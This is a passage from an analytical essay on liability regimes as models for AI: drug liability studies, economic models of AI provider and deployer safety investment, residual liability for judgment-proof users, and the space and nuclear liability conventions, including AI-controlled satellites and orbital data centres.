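Helland and colleagues used private insurance claims from 1997 to 2007, covering 1,227 drugs in all fifty states and the District of Columbia. They compared the number of prescriptions per 1,000 outpatient visits across states with different caps on damages. Caps on punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, reduce drug companies' liability. Non-economic damages compensate for losses such as pain and suffering, and capping them in malpractice cases protects doctors.

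A cap on punitive damages matters to doctors, even though they rarely pay them, because it affects the settlements they are offered. A patient who sues over a drug's side effects usually needs the doctor to testify that the company's warning was unclear. The more the patient could win from the company, the more that testimony is worth, and the better the settlement the patient's lawyer will offer the doctor. A cap can greatly reduce what the patient could win. In 2005 a Texas jury awarded more than $250 million to the widow of a man who had taken the painkiller Vioxx, but the state's cap limited her to at most $26 million.

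Some direct evidence suggests that such deals shift liability. Patients had named a doctor as co-defendant in 56% of the 665 drug liability trials that Helland and colleagues examined. In malpractice cases involving medication errors, doctors paid about 13% to 14% less in states without a cap on punitive damages, while other malpractice payments hardly differed. In one insurer's records, plastic surgeons paid something in 5.4% of claims involving breast implants, where patients could also sue a manufacturer, compared with 11.5% of other claims. The implant figure is weaker evidence because mass litigation may have brought in many claims with little merit.

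The average number of prescriptions per drug followed the predicted pattern where doctors shared the liability:

| Prescriptions per 1,000 visits | Punitive cap (lower supplier liability) | No punitive cap (higher supplier liability) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap for doctors | 1.771 | 1.902 | +7.4% |
| Cap protects doctors | 1.849 | 1.753 | −5.2% |
| All states | 1.804 | 1.845 | +2.3% |

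These are raw averages, and states differ in many ways besides their caps, so Helland and colleagues also compared changes within states over time, allowing for differences between drugs, years and state populations. In this comparison, higher supplier liability raised prescriptions by about 21% where doctors had no cap. Where doctors had a cap, the estimated increase was 6%, too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

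The model predicts no effect in states with a cap for doctors, because little liability is left to shift and the drug company does not change its price for one state. The model therefore doesn't explain the raw fall of 5.2%. The journal version, by Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020), again describes an increase in states without a cap for doctors and a decrease in states with one. The increase appears in every version of the analysis, so it is the more reliable of the two results.

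Liability shifting seems to fit the evidence better than two other explanations. If patients were more willing to take a drug because they could win a large award when it hurt them, prescriptions should also have risen where a cap protected doctors, but they did not reliably do so. Drug companies facing large awards might have given better warnings, which could have made doctors more confident, but a company's warnings are the same nationwide, so they cannot easily explain differences between states. Liability shifting also predicts a smaller effect for drugs that already carried the strongest official warning, because the company had less liability left to take over from doctors. The estimated increase for those drugs was 12% and statistically uncertain, compared with 25% for other drugs.

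The most serious doubt concerns the small number of reforms. Only seven states adopted punitive caps during the period, and some changed both kinds of cap at once. Mississippi adopted both in 2003, for example, and Illinois lost both in 1998. When both caps changed together, their effects are hard to separate from each other or from whatever else was happening in those states. Helland and colleagues looked for unusual movements in prescriptions before the reforms and found none that were statistically significant. However, one of those estimates was more than half the size of the main effect, in the opposite direction, so the check could have missed sizeable movements.

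The 21% figure also looks too large, because juries awarded punitive damages in only 4% of the trials, and malpractice suits cost doctors between 1% and 2% of what patients and insurers spend on doctors. Doctors also dread lawsuits for reasons besides money, which may explain part of the response, but the direction of the result is more credible than its size. The study did not measure harm to patients, so it does not show that the rise in prescriptions caused more injuries. Some of the extra prescriptions may have gone to people whom cautious doctors had previously left untreated.

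The study also tests only half of the formula. Its evidence supports the claim that local professionals use a product more when someone else takes over their liability. The claim that the product's price includes the company's average liability still rests on theory. Comparing states cannot test this because a drug's price is the same in every state, and doctors often do not pay for the drugs they prescribe.

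### Models of AI supply chains

Economists have begun to model the same relationship for AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. More training data makes accidents less frequent, with diminishing returns. The paper starts with the case where only the firms pay for accidents.

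Each firm has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the provider's safety training doesn't cover. Suppose the target is 100 and the provider's training contributes 40 for each firm, so each firm adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, each firm adds only 30, and the chatbots are no safer than before. Total safety rises only if the provider contributes more than 100, in which case the firms add nothing. A law requiring more safety training from the provider could therefore save the firms money without preventing any accidents, if the required minimum were no higher than the firms' target.

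A stricter liability rule for one type of use can also protect people in other uses, depending on who does the last of the safety training. In an appendix, the firms have different accident costs, as they would if medical uses had stricter liability than travel bookings. While all the firms are still adding their own training, a stricter rule for medicine raises the medical firms' safety target but leaves the provider's effort unchanged. Extra work by the provider would only save the firms some training costs, so the provider's reward for it does not depend on the accident rule. If the provider already does all the safety training, the stricter rule for medicine makes it do more, which also benefits the travel agencies' customers.

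The market does not generally produce the right amount of safety. Tsoy finds that firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it bears the whole cost of its training but must bargain for a share of the benefit.

In another appendix, the provider is also liable. If the regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety and profits stay the same because the provider raises its fees to cover what it now owes. If the regulator adds new liability, safety investment rises when the accidents are preventable, but falls when no amount of training would prevent them, because the whole business becomes less profitable.

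In the drug study, by contrast, moving liability from doctors to companies changed what doctors did. The results seem to differ mainly because the contracts do. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates a separate fee with each firm, and in the appendix on provider liability, the two also agree on how much safety training the firm will add. Each firm therefore pays for the liability it creates. A drug company cannot charge doctors more in one state than in another, or make them promise to prescribe carefully. An AI developer's large customers are probably closer to Tsoy's model, and the small ones that sign up online at a standard rate are closer to the drug market.

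A weak safety requirement may leave the final product less safe than no requirement at all. Tsoy discusses a model with this result from Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which has one provider, one firm and a simpler account of safety costs. Safety can fall in the model because the two companies' incentives diverge. One way this could happen is if the provider expects the law to make its customer meet a minimum safety level, and so leaves more of the work to the customer. If that minimum is lower than what the two would have achieved together, the product ends up less safe.

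In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard never lowers safety, though a very strict one may lead firms to do without the AI model or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the disagreement to how Laufer and co-authors represent safety costs, and to their omission of competition between firms and the details of bargaining. Neither paper bases its cost assumptions on measurements of real AI companies, so it is unclear how much weight to give Laufer and co-authors' warning. The warning applies most clearly to minimum standards, because a liability rule has no threshold at which a provider can stop caring about safety unless courts set one through negligence.

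Tsoy's analysis also leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become predictably less frequent with more training, and it assumes that the companies can pay for them. Moving liability between two companies makes a difference if either cannot pay the claims, as when an accident would bankrupt the deployer.

### Making the supplier pay what the user cannot

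Many deployers are small enough to be judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the damages they might owe. For example, a start-up with $2 million that sells medical advice built on someone else's model could face a $10 million claim. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied the same problem with guns, cars and pesticides. If only the user is liable and has few assets, the user buys a cheap and dangerous product, takes too little care with it and uses it too much.

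Their remedy is residual liability, under which the user pays for the harm as far as its assets allow and the manufacturer pays the rest. Suppose the start-up's service has a 1% chance each year of causing the $10 million harm, so the expected harm is $100,000. The start-up's share is $20,000 and the developer's is $80,000. A developer that knows this will add $80,000 to its fee. The start-up then pays the full $100,000 through the fee and its own liability, so it will offer the service only if it is worth that much. The developer has a strong reason to make the model safer, since each accident it prevents saves it money. The start-up will still take too little care, because once it has paid the fee, it bears only $20,000 of the expected harm.

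Hay and Spier show that this is the best available form of strict liability when users are alike and none can pay damages in full. They assume that buyers can see how safe a product is, which is optimistic for AI. But even if the start-up could not judge the model's safety at all, the developer would still have its own $80,000 at stake.

The remedy works less well when rich and poor users pay the same price. Suppose half of the developer's sales go to start-ups like this one and half to hospitals that can pay for any accident they cause. The developer owes an average of $40,000 per customer and adds that to every fee. A start-up then faces $60,000 of its $100,000 harm, and a hospital faces $140,000. The formula is the same as in the drug study, with wealth in place of jurisdiction. The hospital could cut its burden to $60,000 by moving its AI service into a subsidiary with $2 million, much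 as a large company might pass hazardous waste to a small contractor.

Residual liability works even less well when some buyers use the product more dangerously than others. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Of every hundred buyers, 99 do no harm and value it at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If only users are liable, the price is $10, everyone buys, and society gains about $296 per hundred people. Under residual liability, the price has to rise to $13 because the supplier must cover average harm of $3 per buyer. The 99 harmless buyers then leave, the price rises to $310 for the remaining buyer, and society's gain falls to one cent. A general-purpose AI model may have a similar mix of customers, with many harmless users who would give it up over a small price rise and a few dangerous ones who would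 pay far more.

Both problems arise because the manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart. Gun makers have no way to do so, but an AI developer that runs the model on its own servers has a better chance. It can ask a medical start-up for financial accounts or proof of insurance before granting access, charge it more, require human review of its advice, and cut it off if it finds problems in the logs. The last two steps would also address the start-up's lack of care, which residual liability alone does not. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download and run cannot take these steps. It usually charges no fee that it could raise, so residual liability might stop it from publishing.

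Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability works better than user-only liability when enough users are insolvent, and worse when most can pay. Applied to deployers in general, this favours limiting residual liability to uses where many deployers have little money and developers know who their customers are. Deployers could instead be required to carry insurance, but Hay and Spier point out that this would give the manufacturer too little reason to design a safer product. Insurers could partly correct this by charging less for services built on safer models.

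It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the remaining liability should go. The bomb that destroyed the Oklahoma City federal building in 1995 consisted of fertiliser and fuel in a rented truck, and any of the three suppliers could in principle have been held liable. Hay and Spier would put more of the liability on suppliers who can reduce the danger, and on those whose products honest customers could easily replace. They suggest that fertiliser makers are a better choice than fuel companies, because farmers can switch to a fertiliser that does not explode, while owners of diesel engines need diesel. The developer of a medical model is likewise a better choice than the company that rents it computers, because the developer can change how the model behaves.

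All of this depends on the developer having enough money to pay for the harm. If a deployer with $2 million and a developer with $5 billion together cause $50 billion of harm, residual liability raises the amount available to victims from $2 million to about $5 billion. About nine-tenths of the harm is still not reflected in any firm's prices.

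## Space law: strict liability on the ground, fault in orbit

Space law makes the launching state pay for accidents that private firms cause, and states are much richer than any AI developer. *Fault Liability for Third Party Damage in Space* (Hertzfeld, 2010) traces this rule to a 1967 bargain in which the Soviet Union stopped opposing private activity in space and, in return, states accepted responsibility for what their citizens do there. Article VII of that year's Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage on Earth, in the air or in space, and Pedrazzi points out that it does not mention fault. The 1972 Liability Convention introduced the split between strict liability on the ground and fault liability in orbit.

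### What the Convention says

Article II of the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971) makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If Germany and France build a satellite and launch it from Kazakhstan, all three are launching states, and each is liable to a victim for the full amount.

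Article III applies the fault rule when a space object damages another state's space object anywhere other than on the Earth's surface. The rule depends on where the damage occurs, not where the mistake was made. Suppose a controller sends a wrong command and a satellite starts to lose height. If it hits a foreign satellite on the way down, the victim has to prove fault. If it misses and lands on a barn in another country, the launching state is liable without proof of fault.

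Article IV covers damage to third parties. If satellites from states A and B collide and the wreckage damages a house in state C, A and B are both strictly liable, and C can collect full compensation from either. A and B then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish fault. If the wreckage hits C's satellite instead, C has to prove fault, though apparently by only one of A and B.

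Under Article VI, a launching state escapes absolute liability to the extent that the claimant state, or someone it represents, caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. Ordinary carelessness by the victim is not enough, so this defence gives victims less incentive to take care than the contributory negligence defence in Shavell's model. A launching state whose activity broke international law cannot use the defence.

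Article VII takes the launching state's own nationals out of the treaty, along with foreigners who help operate the object or attend the launch by invitation. The result is a second split, by nationality:

| What a satellite damages | When the launching state must pay under the Convention |
|---|---|
| A house abroad, or a foreign aircraft in flight | Always, with a narrow defence |
| Another state's satellite | Only if there was fault |
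| A house owned by one of its own nationals | Never; national law applies |

The Liability Convention sets no ceiling on compensation, unlike the nuclear conventions. Article XII requires enough to restore the victim to the position it would have been in without the damage. But the Convention covers only death, injury, ill health and damage to property. Perry's survey of liability in space, *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (2025), concludes that the Convention excludes purely economic losses.

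The Convention also never defines fault. Perry thinks it could mean negligence, but nobody has settled what a careful satellite operator does, how closely a state must supervise one, or how much evidence a claimant needs. Fault was still on Hertzfeld's (2024) list of undefined terms fourteen years after the original article. The United Nations' guidelines on limiting debris are voluntary, so a state that ignores them has not clearly done anything wrong.

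### One claim in more than fifty years

Perry counts a single use of the Convention since 1972. On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. Canadian forces and nuclear officials searched until October. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) gives the sums:

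| Canadian dollars, millions | Cost of the operation | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 1978 | 12.05 | 4.41 |
| April to October 1978 | 1.92 | 1.63 |
| Total | 13.97 | 6.04 |
| Soviet payment, 1981 | | 3.00 |

Canada claimed only its extra costs, not what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, add that it also left out interest and about $3 million of American help. The Soviet Union paid half the claim, or about a fifth of Canada's total cost, without expressly admitting liability. The developer in the two-setting example also paid a fifth, under a fault rule that victims could hardly use. The settlement shows that an injurer may not pay for all the harm even under a strict liability rule, though one negotiated case cannot show how much injurers usually pay.

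The legal basis of the payment is uncertain too. Canada based its claim first on Article II, but also on the violation of its sovereignty, and Hertzfeld regards the intrusion into Canadian airspace without proper warning as the main written justification. The Soviet Union could have argued that clean-up costs were not "damage" under the Convention, since the debris fell mostly on empty land and hurt nobody, and the settlement did not resolve whether they were.

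Other objects have fallen without leading to a claim. Schwartz and Berlin cite a newspaper count of at least 45 cases before July 1979 in which one country's space debris was found in another, with a Cuban cow as the only known casualty. That month, the American space station Skylab scattered tons of debris over Australia. NASA's general counsel had said beforehand that the United States would pay for any damage, but nobody reported any.

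In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet from the International Space Station went through the roof and two floors of a family's home in Florida (Brown, 2026). Under the Liability Convention, a family abroad would have needed to show only that debris from the station hit their house, but the Convention gives Americans no claim against their own government. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the Florida family would have to prove that a federal employee was negligent, and the government can escape liability if the decision at issue involved policy discretion. NASA can also settle claims voluntarily, normally up to $25,000.

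Collisions in orbit have produced no claims. In 1996 a fragment of a European Ariane rocket hit the French satellite Cerise in the first verified collision between two artificial objects in space. France was a launching state of both, so Cerise's French owner had no claim against France under the Convention.

In the more important case, the working American communications satellite Iridium 33 and the dead Russian military satellite Cosmos 2251 destroyed each other in a collision above Siberia on 10 February 2009. Neither government made a claim. The United States would have had to argue that leaving a dead satellite in orbit was a fault, although no binding rule required Russia to remove it. Russia could have replied that only Iridium 33 could have moved out of the way. The Space Review's *Regulating the void* describes the liability question as still open to debate.

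### Whether fault liability in orbit can compensate anyone

Hertzfeld's main concern is the owner of a working satellite that runs into debris from someone else's collision. Hertzfeld puts the owner's chance of recovering damages in court at almost zero. The owner would have to identify the debris, trace it to a launching state and prove that somebody was at fault for creating it. A court might even decide that the debris was not a "space object". The Convention says this term includes an object's "component parts", which leaves it unclear whether a flake of paint from a satellite counts.

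Diplomats would probably not argue over minor damage, and states have so far settled their differences without a tribunal. Hertzfeld expects this to change as private companies replace governments in orbit, because companies and their insurers will want enforceable judgments. The Liability Convention does little to provide them. Only a state can bring a claim, and if negotiations fail for a year, either side can request a three-member commission. The commission's award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound. As of 2010, no state had requested a commission.

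Hertzfeld proposes strict liability for damage to uninvolved parties in orbit. States would then have a reason to require insurance for a satellite's whole life, to track their objects better, and to keep old satellites able to manoeuvre. The proposal would not cover debris already in orbit, since its owners launched it under the old rules.

Under a strict liability rule, a claimant would not have to prove fault but would still have to prove whose debris it was. Völkerrechtsblog's *How Millions of Untraced Pieces of Space Debris Challenge Attribution* (2026) puts the number of pieces in orbit at over 170 million, and some are impossible to track or attribute. Even a tracked piece may come from a collision between two countries' satellites. Hertzfeld expects tracking to improve, which would help with large fragments first. For smaller ones, switching from fault to strict liability might make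 very little difference.

Perry reviews several ways to handle damage from debris that can't be traced to a state. Satellite owners could insure their own losses, which would compensate them but give whoever made the debris no reason to make less. Launching states could pay into a common fund in advance, but a state that has already paid has little reason to be careful. Or each state could pay for untraceable damage in proportion to its share of the traceable debris. If one state's objects account for 30% of that debris, it would pay $60 million towards a $200 million loss. This would give it only a weak reason to create less debris, because most of the benefit would go to other states.

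Fritz defends the present rule by arguing that orbit is dangerous and that operators there have limited control and imperfect information. This argument seems weak to me, since an operator also has little control over where a dead satellite falls, and the treaty imposes strict liability there. Dembling's argument from shared risk is a better defence, at least for two working satellites, which can both move. Hertzfeld accepts that fault liability "does not present any unusual problems" in that case. But a dead satellite cannot move, and its owner has nothing left to lose in a collision, so the risk it poses to others is almost as one-sided as the risk a falling satellite poses to a house. The case for strict liability in orbit is therefore strongest for dead satellites and debris, and keeping the fault rule for collisions between working satellites would do little harm.

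The treaty looks unlikely to be amended because governments are reluctant to reopen it and risk others changing more basic principles. Some are making narrower arrangements instead. EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* (2026) reports a non-binding arrangement, published on 4 December, on who is responsible at each of five stages of a joint mission to service satellites or remove debris. The arrangement leaves insurance to separate agreements for each mission. This works between partners who can negotiate beforehand, but the owner of a satellite that debris happens to hit can't negotiate with whoever is responsible before the collision.

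### How the bill reaches the company

If the state pays and the company does not, liability gives the company no reason to take care. Perry regards this as the most serious defect of the treaty system. If one company's spacecraft damages another company's property abroad, the victim's government brings a claim against the launching state, and neither company is a party to it. The launching state remains liable however many times the satellite is sold.

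National law partly restores the connection by letting the government recover the money from the operator. Perry gives eight examples, including Austria, Sweden and South Korea. Some of these laws cap what the operator owes, often at the amount of its compulsory insurance. Victims may also be able to sue the operator directly under ordinary national law, and several European countries make operators strictly liable for damage on the ground.

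In the United States, a company needs a federal licence to launch a spacecraft or bring one back, and must insure against the maximum probable loss to others. The statute caps the required cover for third-party claims at $500 million. If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today, provided Congress appropriates the money. The company is liable for anything beyond that. Congress has repeatedly renewed this provision for limited periods.

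If a launch's maximum probable loss is $100 million, the company insures that amount, and a careful company may get a lower premium. The government pays for losses between $100 million and about $4 billion, and doesn't charge the company for this cover. A $2 billion accident therefore costs the company no more than a $100 million one, just as it would under a liability cap. Only the licensing authority gives the company a reason to prevent accidents of that size, apart from its reputation and the loss of its own rocket.

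Estonia's cabinet backed a bill on 26 November 2026 that would normally require satellite operators to carry €60 million of insurance per incident. According to Teige (2026), in *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance*, the state could recover all of any international compensation from the operator, even one that was not at fault. The bill would change the incentives of established operators more than those of small ones. If a satellite caused €300 million of damage abroad, a rich operator would owe the €240 million above its policy, so it would have reason to prevent such an accident. A start-up with assets of €20 million could pay only €80 million, including the insurance, and taxpayers would bear the other €220 million.

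Such differences give companies a reason to choose where they launch. Perry warns that varying national rules could lead to a race to the bottom among launching countries. Hertzfeld wants the rules to be uniform enough that companies cannot avoid safety costs by moving. Neither measures how much activity has moved.

### Do operators take more care to protect people on the ground?

No study seems to have compared operators' care over re-entry with their care over collisions, so the treaty's most useful lesson for AI is apparently untested. The available evidence on debris concerns regulation rather than liability. *From debris mitigation to orbital sustainability* (Turnock, 2026) reports that operators, particularly commercial ones, increasingly follow the standards for limiting debris, but the amount of debris continues to grow. Even with no further launches, it would grow through collisions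 among objects already in orbit. This shows that present efforts are insufficient, but it does not show that the fault rule is the cause, since much of the debris predates the current standards.

A rough calculation suggests that liability to people on the ground has little direct effect on how operators dispose of ordinary satellites. NASA's debris standard accepts an uncontrolled re-entry if the chance of injuring anyone is below 1 in 10,000. If an injury led to $10 million in compensation, the expected liability at that limit would be $1,000. Carrying extra fuel to steer the satellite into an empty stretch of ocean costs far more. Operators who do so are more likely responding to the regulator's limit and the fear of bad publicity. Liability matters more for a satellite with a nuclear reactor, because the possible damage is much larger.

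In orbit, an operator also has its own property to protect. If a $100 million satellite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed in a collision each year, its owner expects to lose $100,000 a year and will pay to avoid debris even without legal liability. That incentive ends when the satellite stops working. Venting leftover fuel so that a dead satellite doesn't explode, or bringing it down promptly, mainly protects other people's satellites. Operators are most likely to neglect these precautions when the fault rule is nearly unusable, and regulators have concentrated on them. For example, American regulators require operators to move retired geostationary satellites out of the way.

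The split in liability can even discourage prompt disposal of dead satellites. Bringing one down reduces the danger in orbit, where the launching state will probably never pay, and increases the danger on the ground, where it is strictly liable. A state or company that cared only about its liability would leave the satellite in orbit. The sums are small for most satellites, but the two-setting example left out this kind of precaution, which makes one setting safer and the other more dangerous. An AI safeguard could do the same, for example if a model refuses medical questions in a country with strict liability and its users turn to a worse source elsewhere.

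Liability may still matter indirectly, by influencing the rules that governments make. By 2010, according to Hertzfeld, every country that launched rockets had licensing and some form of insurance or state cover for launches, while very few had laws on activity in orbit. This pattern is consistent with governments regulating most closely where they are most likely to pay, but it is only weak evidence for that theory because governments have other reasons to regulate. Rockets are full of explosive fuel and take off near people, so governments would surely have regulated launches anyway. The Outer Space Treaty also requires states to authorise and supervise private activity in orbit, regardless of who would pay for an accident.

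### When an AI flies the satellite

Some satellites already avoid collisions with little human involvement, and AI could take over more of these decisions. Suppose a company in state A buys navigation software for its satellite from an AI developer in state B. The software misreads sensor data and steers the satellite into one belonging to state C. To hold A liable, C would have to show that A, or someone for whom A is responsible, was at fault.

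The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group on AI in space, asks whether the fault in such a case would lie with the operator or the developer. It presents two views. The first is that an AI failure is like any other software fault, and existing product liability law can deal with it. The second is that a system that adapts and makes its own decisions is too unpredictable for the existing rules. I find the first view more convincing for operators, because handing control to a system they cannot predict, without testing it properly or keeping a way to override it, is a human decision that a tribunal could call a fault.

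C has a harder case if the operator tested the software properly and the mistake was entirely the developer's, because C then has to establish that A is responsible for a company in B. State B is not liable under the Convention unless it was also a launching state, so C could prove that somebody was careless and still recover nothing. One member of the working group thought that B could be responsible under the Outer Space Treaty, because B may be the only state able to supervise the developer's updates. Others would hold the state that operates the satellite responsible. Even if B were responsible for supervision, that alone would not make it a launching state.

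None of this matters if the satellite comes down on a house in State C, because State A then pays regardless of who wrote the software. Autonomous control therefore widens the practical difference between liability in orbit and liability on the ground, since it adds another party to blame in orbit but changes nothing on the ground. It might narrow the difference if satellites logged every decision and investigators could read the logs, as they do with an aircraft's flight recorder. But the Convention does not expressly entitle a claimant to see an operator's records.

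The problem is worse when control of a satellite changes, because the original launching state remains liable to foreign victims. The working group recommends that responsibility for an AI-controlled satellite should pass to a new operator who buys it in orbit. A sales contract can arrange this between the companies, but it does not end the launching state's liability. That state also remains liable if a hostile party seizes the satellite. *Closing the Liability Loophole* describes how someone could bring down another state's space object to cause harm and leave the launching state with the liability.

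### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to run AI models in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission to approve up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Google had already announced plans to launch two test satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027.

Suppose a hospital in Brazil uses a model that runs on one of these satellites, launched from the United States, and the model recommends a dose that kills a patient. If the satellite "caused" the death within the meaning of Article II, the United States would be strictly liable to Brazil. If not, the Convention would not apply, and Brazilian or American law would determine who pays.

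The wording leaves some room for the broad reading. The patient died on the Earth's surface, loss of life counts as damage, and the definition of a space object includes its component parts, which would cover the processors that produced the answer. Article II does not require the satellite to touch anyone. Lawyers have had a similar argument about navigation satellites, whose signals could send a ship onto rocks. The working group reports that lawyers still disagree about whether a space object has to be tangible, and that AI has revived the question.

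The narrow reading starts from the drafters' concern with crashes and collisions. Perry distinguishes damage that a space object causes from wrongs that people commit on board, and the Convention covers only the first. Perry's example of a wrong with effects on Earth is an allegation that an astronaut broke into a spouse's bank account from the space station. Nobody would say that the station caused the loss. On this view, the dose came from a model that happened to run in orbit, and the developer's conduct is what matters.

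The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail, mainly because the broad one has strange results. Under the broad reading, if a doctor gave bad advice over a satellite phone and the patient died, the satellite's launching state could be liable for the death. The same AI model would also fall under different rules depending on whether a server in Texas or one in orbit handled the request. The danger to the patient would be identical, and the hospital and patient might not know which server had answered. But no tribunal has ruled on the question, so a company planning an orbital data centre cannot be certain which reading would apply.

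Even the broad reading would leave most AI harms outside the Convention. It would not cover fraud or lost business, which are purely economic, or Americans harmed by an American satellite. The narrow reading, for its part, does not let a developer escape liability by moving its servers into space. The Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registered it, so a developer might look for a launching country with lenient laws. But an injured patient could still argue that the law of the place of injury applies, and Perry notes that courts choosing between that law and the law of the place of conduct tend to pick whichever favours the victim.

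The treaty applies much more clearly to the physical danger from these satellites. If a million of them each lasted five years, 200,000 would come down every year. If each re-entry carried the highest risk that NASA's standard accepts, they would injure about 20 people a year, and compensation of $10 million per person would total $200 million a year. Satellites that burn up completely would do far less harm. But an expected cost of $1,000 per satellite, though too small to affect the design of any one of them, could become substantial across the whole fleet. Launching states would owe the foreign victims' share of it without any proof of fault.

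## Nuclear law: one payer, strict liability and a ceiling

The space treaty does not cap what a launching state owes when its satellite falls on a house abroad. If radiation from a nuclear power plant makes a house uninhabitable, the plant's operator pays instead of the state, usually up to a cap, and must insure against this liability. Nuclear law is therefore more useful than space law for studying caps and compulsory insurance.

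### What the conventions have in common

Western European countries signed the Paris Convention in 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) administers, is open to any country. After the Chernobyl accident, the Joint Protocol of 1988 linked the two, so that victims in a country belonging to one can claim under the other. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997 adds an international fund and admits countries that belong to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, such as the United States. Revision is slow, and the Paris Convention's 2004 amendments took effect only in 2022, according to the *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body.

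Liability is strict under both conventions. The Paris text, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005), requires proof only that a nuclear incident at the plant, or involving material from it, caused the damage. The IAEA's *1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997) calls the operator's liability "absolute". Operators are not liable for damage from war, and national law may let courts reduce awards to grossly negligent victims.

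Both conventions also channel liability to the operator, which can recover from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. Victims know whom to sue, and insurers do not have to cover dozens of suppliers for the same accident. But suppliers have less to lose, so the operator has to use contracts and inspections to get good parts.

Countries in the Paris system must make operators liable for at least €700 million per accident, with lower minimums for low-risk sites and transport. The operator must insure that amount or provide equivalent security. If the insurance or security falls short, the government covers the shortfall, up to a limit that must be at least €700 million. The revised Vienna Convention sets a lower minimum of 300 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or roughly $400 million.

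Insurers share these risks in pools. WNTI's *Nuclear Liability in Transport* (2026) counts 26 active pools, which also reinsure one another. Cover has grown as legal requirements have increased. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021) reports that the British pool's capacity rose from about €200 million in 2004 to €1.2 billion in 2021. Insurers can evidently adapt to a higher liability limit when they have years to prepare. Private insurers still do not cover everything the conventions require, such as some environmental damage, and in some countries the state fills the gap.

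Finally, a single court hears all the claims from one accident, normally in the country where it happened. Germans harmed by an accident in France must sue in France, but other member countries have to enforce the judgment. The poisoned patient in the earlier AI example, where the developer, server and clinic are in three countries, can't be sure which court will hear the claim or whether other countries will enforce its judgment.

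### Where place still matters

The place of the accident decides which court hears the claims, but the operator's home country sets the ceiling. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) shows how much these ceilings differ:

| Country | What a power plant's operator can owe per accident |
|---|---|
| France | €700 million |
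| Belgium | €1.2 billion |
| Spain | €1.2 billion, but less for victims in some countries |
| Finland | No limit for damage in Finland; €1.2 billion for damage abroad |
| Germany | No limit; compulsory cover of €2.5 billion |
| Japan | No limit; compulsory cover of ¥120 billion |

A €1 billion accident would cost a Belgian operator the full amount and a French one €700 million. Public funds would pay the remaining €300 million in France, so the difference affects operators more than victims.

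The victims' location can also determine whether a convention applies. The Paris Convention covers damage in member countries, Vienna Convention countries linked to it, countries without nuclear installations, and countries whose own laws give equivalent rights. A country with reactors but no treaty ties or equivalent law can fall outside it. WNTI explains that victims there may sue anyone they hold responsible, including the carrier, but must prove fault. Some governments stay out of the conventions because they do not want their citizens to have to sue abroad, in a foreign language, for a capped sum.

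Nuclear law is split, with strict liability for some victims and fault-based liability for others. This split probably has little effect on how carefully operators run reactors, because most reactor safety measures protect both groups. A containment building, for example, protects people downwind whatever treaties their governments have signed.

Transport is different because a shipper can choose its route. A country may require a foreign operator sending nuclear material across its land to accept higher liability, up to the limit for its own operators. It cannot do so for ships exercising the right of innocent passage through its waters. If a land route would raise the limit from €80 million to €1.2 billion, the shipper has a reason to go by sea. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Fact Sheet on Transport and Transit of Nuclear Substances* (2025) warns that different limits may affect the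 route, the means of transport and which operator takes on the liability. This is expert opinion that liability rules can move risk, but the fact sheet does not count the shipments affected.

It can be unclear when liability passes from sender to receiver. WNTI notes that if it passes on loading, that could mean when the crane's hook attaches to the package, when the package rises, or when the hook lets go. A gap between two insurance policies could leave the carrier facing the claims.

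### The American system

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power and guarantee money for victims. After a severe release of radiation, a reactor's owner must waive most of its legal defences, so its liability is close to strict. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of compensation for an accident at a large reactor:

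| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the plant where the accident happened | First $500 million |
| Retrospective charge | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, equally | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million |
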